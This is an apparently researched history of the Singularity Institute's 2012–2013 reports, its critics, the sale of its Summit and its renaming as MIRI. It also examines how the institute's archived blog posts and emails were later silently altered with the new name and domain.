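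*Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, January 2012* (2012), published on 5 February, reported that SIAI still needed about $30,000 for its fundraising drive. The drive closed fifteen days later, and roughly half of its final total arrived in that time. SIAI also announced that Anissimov had finished thanking its 2011 donors, and it asked anyone he had missed to write in.

Readers could also follow the progress of papers. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom submitted a paper to a journal in January 2012. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon released a draft of their overview of the intelligence explosion in February, according to MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, February 2012* (2012).

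The last report in the series seems to be MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, May 2012* (2012). Its first entry is a series of posts by Muehlhauser that estimated the cost of many specific projects to reduce AI risk. The posts at least began to answer Karnofsky's complaint in January that SIAI had not explained how it would use more money.

### Karnofsky's review

In May 2012, Karnofsky published his full assessment, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explaining to LessWrong readers why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. He thought withholding money would probably serve the institute's mission better than donating. Much of his case concerned AI itself, but he also treated the institute's public writing and record as evidence of its competence.

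Karnofsky reasoned that since SIAI existed partly to warn people about AI, it ought to be good at explaining the danger. He had read a very large share of what it had published and found no clear answer to his three main objections. One was about the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps is a tool in his sense because it works out the best route and leaves the user to decide whether to take it, whereas an agent would work out the best action and take it. He thought advanced AI could run as a tool and would be much safer that way, yet SIAI had published almost nothing on why it should expect agents.

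His other complaints were about what outsiders could use to judge the institute:

- He had seen no public statement from Peter Thiel or Ray Kurzweil, its best-known supporters, that endorsed its specific views. From their talks at the Summits, he suspected that they disagreed with it.
- The strategic plan and monthly reports had made SIAI more open, but he still found no clear measures of success in them, apart from basic tasks such as a new website and vague aims such as more papers.
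- Staff seemed to spend most of their time on LessWrong posts and rationality training, and little on the theory of Friendly AI.
- The theft of 2009 had cost more than a fifth of that year's budget, and SIAI had never published a satisfactory account of what happened.

Muehlhauser had read a draft and largely agreed. He told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or wrong for reasons that SIAI had never clearly explained in writing. In a comment under the review he listed what had changed since September 2011. Before then, the institute had no strategic plan, no working donor database and "very little communication about what SI is doing". It now had the plan and the database, communicated more about its work, and had three or four people regularly checking its bank accounts. It had also won court judgments for much of the stolen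 money. He described the organisation as "finally reaching a 'basic' level" of function, not a great one.

Yudkowsky objected that none of this could have happened without more funding than in earlier years. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, writing that many of the changes cost very little and came from a beginner's guide to running a charity. When he telephoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody from SIAI had asked for their advice before. He also admitted that in April 2011, three months before SIAI opened its summer appeal, he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate, because he could see the institute from the inside. Yudkowsky then explained that he had known he could not run the organisation himself, and that the funding had kept it going until it found someone who could.

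Readers of *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* reacted to this candour in different ways. One said they had fallen in love with SIAI. Another thought Muehlhauser seemed to be bragging about not being completely incompetent. A third asked whether, if the staff had ignored standard advice on running a charity, they were also missing the basics when they disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. Few donors could judge the institute's argument about AI for themselves, so it was reasonable for them to look at how carefully it handled things they could judge, even though bad bookkeeping doesn't make an argument wrong.

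The longer replies came on LessWrong that summer. On 12 June Yudkowsky argued that tool AI has hidden dangers of its own, and that making either kind of AI safe takes the same experts, whom SIAI wanted to recruit. On 10 July Muehlhauser conceded that the institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements. He explained that it had put building a movement ahead of research because a Friendly AI team would need at least a few million dollars a year and enough good mathematicians who cared about the problem. He listed Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, the Harry Potter story and the Summit as achievements. Karnofsky had enjoyed all three but didn't find them sufficient.

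### The newsletter and the plan's first year

In July 2012 SIAI replaced the monthly report with an email newsletter, which it also posted on the blog. The first issue, now kept under the institute's later name (MIRI, 2012), opens with a greeting from Muehlhauser and a request for donations. It then covers a new website, a profile of a donor (Liptrap, the treasurer), a video of an old Summit talk, ways to volunteer and links to news about robots. The monthly reports had listed who worked on what. The newsletter was easier to read and better suited to raising money, but it gave a less complete record of the month.

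In that issue, SIAI told subscribers that it had achieved most of the near-term goals in its strategic plan and gave eleven examples, but it left out the goals it had missed. At the end of the month, Muehlhauser went through all 20 goals in a LessWrong post, *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan* (2012). He gives no total, but his comments suggest that SIAI had largely met twelve, partly met four and done little on the other four. It had gained sponsors for the Summit, recruited researchers and set up the rationality spin-off, now called the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). It still had no audit, because it first needed a bookkeeper to put its accounts in order, and it had dropped the goal of having five independent board members.

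The four neglected goals were solving problems in Friendly AI theory, estimating the risk from AI, applying for grants and reaching the wider public. The first two were part of the research strategy that opened the plan. Muehlhauser had never expected to solve Friendly AI problems by the end of 2012, but he regretted the lack of work on estimating risk and would have liked to hire a researcher for it. Yudkowsky's book on rationality was also delayed. SIAI had called it "already mostly written" in the first progress report, but it was now on hold until a professional author was free to work on it. One commenter found this the only real disappointment in the review.

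The August newsletter, as MIRI preserves it, has a much shorter version. It lists the plan's four top priorities (public research, outreach and fundraising, a better-run organisation, and the Summit) and marks each one "Check". Muehlhauser still thought the institute was "a bit behind" where he had hoped, mainly because it had put so much into CFAR. The excerpt ends there, but subscribers could follow a link to the full post, where he also reported that a donor had never paid a $46,000 pledge and that SIAI had been "in pretty bad shape" when he arrived.

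The priorities were so broad that it would have been hard not to meet them. As evidence that it had met the first, SIAI said it had more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all past years combined. The report for March, which MIRI posted on 6 April, had made the same claim about papers "forthcoming" in 2012, and had counted papers by unpaid research associates as well as staff. SIAI gave no number either time. Muehlhauser had argued that journals were rarely worth the trouble, so this was an odd measure for him to choose, though it did answer critics who wanted outside judgment.

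The August issue also has an interview with Robin Powell, who had given $200 a month since 2004 and had sometimes borrowed from friends to get by. These donations made Powell the institute's eighth-largest publicly listed donor, a sign of how few named donors made large gifts. Summit tickets, which cost $50 in 2007, now cost $635.

SIAI filled its summer match on 29 July, two days early, so Karnofsky's review had not driven away its regular supporters. One LessWrong reader, however, learned of the July drive only from Muehlhauser's review of the plan and wondered how many others had missed it. In late September another reader asked what had happened to Yudkowsky's posts on open problems in Friendly AI, which Muehlhauser had promised for late August.

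### The sale of the Summit and the new name

In December 2012 the Singularity Institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate teaching organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded. Its newsletter that month doesn't give the price. Most of the money would go into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team, so the institute still needed donations for its daily work. It agreed to change its name, and it would help produce the Summit in some later years.

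Muehlhauser called this the biggest shift in the institute's operations since the Summit began. SIAI had spent 12 years mainly on building a movement, and he now declared "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". He wrote that SIAI had enough supporters to find qualified researchers among them, if it could afford to pay them. He had been pressing for such a change since his appointment, and it addressed Karnofsky's complaint that the staff spent their time on things other than research. It did not address Karnofsky's deeper doubt about whether theory written so far ahead of the technology would be useful.

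The newsletter gave a first sign of the new direction when it reported that a week-long mathematics workshop in November had produced a "significant result", but it did not say what the result was. MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013) explained that four researchers had found a way to use probabilities to avoid some classical paradoxes of self-reference, which arise when a logical system is used to reason about its own statements. The researchers hoped that the approach might also get around Löb's theorem, which limits how far such a system can prove that its own proofs are reliable, but they had not yet tried this.

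Michael Anissimov left in January 2013. Muehlhauser attributed this to the sale of the Summit, which Anissimov had helped to organise, and to major changes in the institute's communications strategy. He thanked Anissimov for taking on the institute's public communications unasked when he saw that nobody else was doing it.

On 30 January the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with its mission unchanged. The immediate reason was the agreement with Singularity University, since people confused the two organisations. In MIRI's market research, researchers had also said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name. They pointed out that an organisation's work can change, so its name should be general. MIRI gave the Santa Fe Institute and the Stanford AI Laboratory as examples of general names, and added that its new name was easy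 to spell and suited its turn to technical research.

Most people who commented on LessWrong approved of the new name. Several disliked the word "Singularity". One thought it sounded pseudoscientific, and another said it had lost its meaning, a problem Yudkowsky had tried to fix in 2007 by distinguishing three schools of thought about the Singularity. One commenter had found that nearly everyone outside the two organisations confused them, including almost every journalist. Most of the doubts were minor, such as that the new name was awkward to say aloud, that somebody else owned miri.org, and that a search for "Miri" led first to an episode of *Star Trek*. One person missed the old name, and another observed that the same people were still doing the same things.

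The web address changed twice in less than a year. The blog was still at singinst.org in mid-June 2012, when SIAI posted its report for May, but by the first newsletter in July the institute had a new site at singularity.org. MIRI stayed there for four weeks after the renaming, then opened intelligence.org on 28 February 2013. MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) explains that the new home page prominently featured its research and research advisers, while recordings of the Summits from 2006 to 2012 went into an archive. By March, email to the institute's addresses at singinst.org and singularity.org no longer arrived.

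## What survives of the posts and emails, and how they were altered

MIRI still keeps the old blog on its website, as the oldest part of a list headed "MIRI Updates". In 2026 the list had about 90 pages of six posts each, or roughly 540 posts. About 13 of them date from before 2012, and only seven of those from before July 2011.

### The surviving posts

The last page of MIRI's list has the four oldest posts: Yudkowsky's two essays from 2007, Vassar's self-introduction from February 2009, and the launch of a fundraising drive in December 2009. It has nothing from 2008. Under "News", MIRI has three more posts from 2010 and early 2011, all about fundraising drives. The other six posts, which MIRI lists together, date from July to December 2011 and include the strategic plan and a long interview about the institute's ideas.

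The oldest surviving post appeared six weeks after KurzweilAI reported the blog's launch, so the first posts are missing. Seven of the 13 surviving posts announce a fundraising drive or its result. Other people's copies and links record a wider range of posts than MIRI's site, where the early blog looks like little more than a series of appeals.

*Singularity Institute Research Challenge* (Khan, 2010), on *Discover* magazine's website, reproduces the start of a last-minute appeal. The shortfall given in the appeal matches the one in Anissimov's blog post of late February 2010. The table lists posts missing from MIRI's list.

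| Missing post | Date | How it is known |
|---|---|---|
| "5-min Singularity Intro" | By 29 May 2007 | A reader's blog reproduced much of it |
| Interview with Aubrey de Grey | 18 June 2007 | Fight Aging! linked to it |
| Short-term research programme | 2007 | A LessWrong member quoted it at length |
| Launch of The Uncertain Future | 12 December 2009 | Timelines cites it |
| Last-minute appeal for the research challenge | Late February 2010 | Khan and a LessWrong member copied the opening |
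| Max Tegmark joins the advisory board | 3 March 2010 | Dai gave its web address in an email |
| Singularity Institute credit card | 22 July 2011 | A subscriber's email contains it |

MIRI (2011) has only one post for 22 July 2011, the summer fundraising appeal. But MIRI, then called SIAI, emailed two posts from that day to the blog's subscribers, and someone put the email on a personal blog on 2 August. The other post advertised a Capital One credit card that would send the institute $50 after the holder's first purchase, 2% of spending on petrol and groceries, and 1% of most other spending. In the appeal, posted later the same day, SIAI listed advertising the card among its plans for the coming year.

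MIRI has given no known reason for the gaps. It kept appeals for drives that ended more than a decade ago, so it did not simply clear out expired notices. Posts may have gone missing when the institute moved its website in 2012 and again in 2013. A garbled apostrophe in the post on the summer 2011 result suggests that the text went through at least one imperfect conversion. The share of posts that has disappeared is unknown because no one knows how many SIAI published.

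### The new name in old posts

Posts from as early as 2007 now contain the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which the institute took in January 2013. In MIRI's copy of "The Power of Intelligence", from 2007, Yudkowsky mentions venture capitalists who ask what would happen commercially if the "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" built a true AI. Vassar's 2009 post now begins "Many friends of MIRI".

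Earlier copies show the original wording of two of the altered posts. The summer 2011 appeal on MIRI's site promises to match "every donation to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute", but the email to subscribers and a LessWrong member's copy both have "every donation to the Singularity Institute". In the December 2010 appeal on MIRI's site, Jaan Tallinn praises "the importance of MIRI's work", where the LessWrong copy has "SIAI's work".

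Tallinn's case is more serious than the others because the words are a signed endorsement. The same change appears in a supporter's words that Muehlhauser quoted in the first progress report, in January 2012. The supporter is now quoted as admiring the "Machine Intelligence Research Institute", a name the organization took a year later. MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) also has the new name in a passage presented as a radio programme's own summary of an interview with Anna Salamon.

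That newsletter is dated 9 January, three weeks before the renaming, yet Muehlhauser greets "friends of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute" in it. Someone almost certainly changed the text afterwards. The staff may already have settled on the name, since MIRI (2013) wrote on 30 January that it had been growing on them for some weeks, but they would hardly have used it in a mass email before announcing it. The newsletter also describes Vassar as having resigned from MIRI more than a year earlier.

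The replacement was incomplete. On one page of MIRI's list, the December 2012 winter appeal and the January newsletter have the new name, but the December newsletter has the old one. The December newsletter may have kept the old name because SIAI announced in it that "the Singularity Institute will change its name", which would make no sense with the new name. Some of the posts' web addresses also still contain the old name.

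MIRI most likely made the change when it moved to intelligence.org and introduced a new design and new pages for the whole site. It probably just wanted consistency. Writers often use an organisation's present name when describing its past, as Timelines does throughout its chronology. But Timelines is a later account, whereas MIRI's copies are supposed to be documents of their time, and they have no notice of the change. The arguments and sums of money are unchanged wherever an early copy allows a comparison. The change is mainly a problem for people who quote the posts or search MIRI's site for what the Singularity Institute wrote about itself.

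### Web addresses from the future

The alterations also appear outside MIRI's own site. In the SL4 mailing list archive, Emerson's invitation to the 2007 Summit comes from an intelligence.org address and directs readers to that domain for tickets. The institute did not open a website there until 2013, and when it announced its new name, it still had to move its email accounts to the domain.

A second copy of the press release confirms that the ticket page was originally at singinst.org. Christine Peterson, one of the speakers, posted this copy on the day the release came out, in Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology and the wildcard of advanced software* (2007). Software rebuilt the SL4 archive on 17 July 2013, after the move, and Emerson's message there still mentions singinst.org twice, once in his signature. Someone evidently replaced the old domain but missed these two mentions. The old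 addresses no longer worked, so there was a practical reason to replace them, but the 2007 email now contains addresses that nobody could have used in 2007.

The LessWrong copy of the December 2010 appeal keeps the name SIAI throughout but gives a contact address at intelligence.org, which also can't be original. MIRI's own copy has a different mailbox at the same domain. The original address was presumably at singinst.org, but neither copy preserves it.

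In a milder case on Yudkowsky's personal website, a line above his essay on the three schools now lists it as first appearing on the "Machine Intelligence Research Institute blog" in September 2007. At the foot of the page, Yudkowsky (2007) allows anyone to copy the essay if the text is unaltered. The essay itself does not mention the institute, so replacing the institute's name affected only the notes around it.

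### The December 2012 newsletter and its correction

The December 2012 newsletter survives in two copies, one on MIRI's site and one that a subscriber, John Maloney, forwarded to several Google groups on 18 December. Both begin "Dear friends of the Singularity Institute" and misspell the institute's name as "Singulairty" in the same place, so the web version has had very little editing.

The web version lists eight backers of the winter match, among them Edwin Evans and Mihály Barasz, and ends with links to news stories. The email as it appears in the Google groups has neither the list nor the links. Maloney may have cut them, or they may have been only on the web.

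The web version also has a warning above an item about a new paper, saying that the paper's findings are "based on a dataset error". The paper was "How We're Predicting AI — or Failing To", by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of SIAI. Two SIAI researchers, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, had searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI, going back to the 1950s, of which 95 gave a timeline for its arrival.

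Armstrong and Sotala used the collection to test two popular beliefs about such forecasts. They found no sign of the "Maes–Garreau law", which holds that people expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives. They did find some support for the belief that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, since many predictions fell in that range, whether made in the 1950s or the 2000s. They also found no clear difference between the predictions of experts and non-experts. SIAI concluded that nobody could confidently say AI was near or far off, and that people should plan for a wide range of dates.

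Armstrong and Sotala thought one column of the spreadsheet recorded whether a forecaster was an expert, but it recorded the kind of reasoning behind the prediction. This error removes the support for their finding about expertise. The 15-to-25-year pattern doesn't depend on that column, although MIRI's warning doesn't distinguish between the paper's findings.

The forwarded email doesn't include the warning, so MIRI added it later. MIRI left the original item unchanged and marked the addition as a note, with a link to an explanation on the website of AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts. Readers can see what SIAI told its supporters in 2012 and why they should not rely on it. MIRI could have handled its name change the same way, with one line at the top of each old post.

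### The missing emails

Much less remains of the emails than of the blog, at least before the newsletter began in July 2012. Emerson's first bulletin of 2004 and his Summit invitation of 2007 survive because he sent them to SL4, which kept a public archive. It is unknown whether the bulletin continued to appear every two months, as he had planned.

Unlike the letters SIAI wrote to supporters, the July 2011 email came from a Google service that collected new blog posts and sent them to anyone who had signed up. The copy has Anissimov's Gmail address beside the blog's name, which suggests he set up the service. Because the service sent whole posts, subscribers from those years may still have some of the missing ones in their inboxes.

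No private letter from SIAI to its donors in these years has been found. In its January 2013 newsletter, MIRI listed a "regular newsletter" and its first comprehensive donor database among its achievements of 2012. SIAI seems unlikely to have written to its donors often before it had a full list of them.

The institute didn't post the July 2012 newsletter on its blog until 6 August, according to Timelines. There are no public figures for how many people received or read the newsletters. The institute probably had some, since the forwarded December email links to an image of the kind mailing services use to count how many people open a message.

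### How to recover the original wording

LessWrong is the easiest place to start looking for the appeals of 2010 and 2011, because members often pasted the text there within days. These copies are good evidence of the names and arguments SIAI used, but poor evidence of its web and email addresses. Some include only the opening paragraphs.

A forwarded email preserves the wording as of a known date in a copy MIRI doesn't control, but the person who forwards it can cut or change the text. Peterson's copy of the 2007 press release has "The Singularity Summit speakers" where Emerson's has "Confirmed Summit speakers". Mailing lists can also show that a post existed without preserving its text. The link in Dai's March 2010 message contains only the date and headline of the Tegmark post.

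Such a link is still useful, because a reader can enter it in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of dated copies of web pages. A copy from before 2013, found under the old address, is the best evidence of what appeared on the blog. Two copies from different dates can also show roughly when a page changed. Timelines used this method to date singinst.org's redirect to singularity.org, which began between 16 and 28 June 2012.

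The Wayback Machine doesn't hold private emails, and a page may have existed even if the archive has no copy of it. Captures of Singularity.org need to be checked by date, because the domain seems to have hosted an unrelated blog before the institute had it, and Singularity University was running it by August 2013.

### The updates page in 2026

MIRI still invites readers to subscribe to "MIRI Updates", but it now posts there infrequently. Judging by how far the oldest posts moved down the list, it added only about three between July and November 2026. The institute, which had turned to mathematics in 2013, announced in January 2024 that it had moved its priorities towards policy and public communication, and it called for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the case for the danger of such AI in their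 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025.
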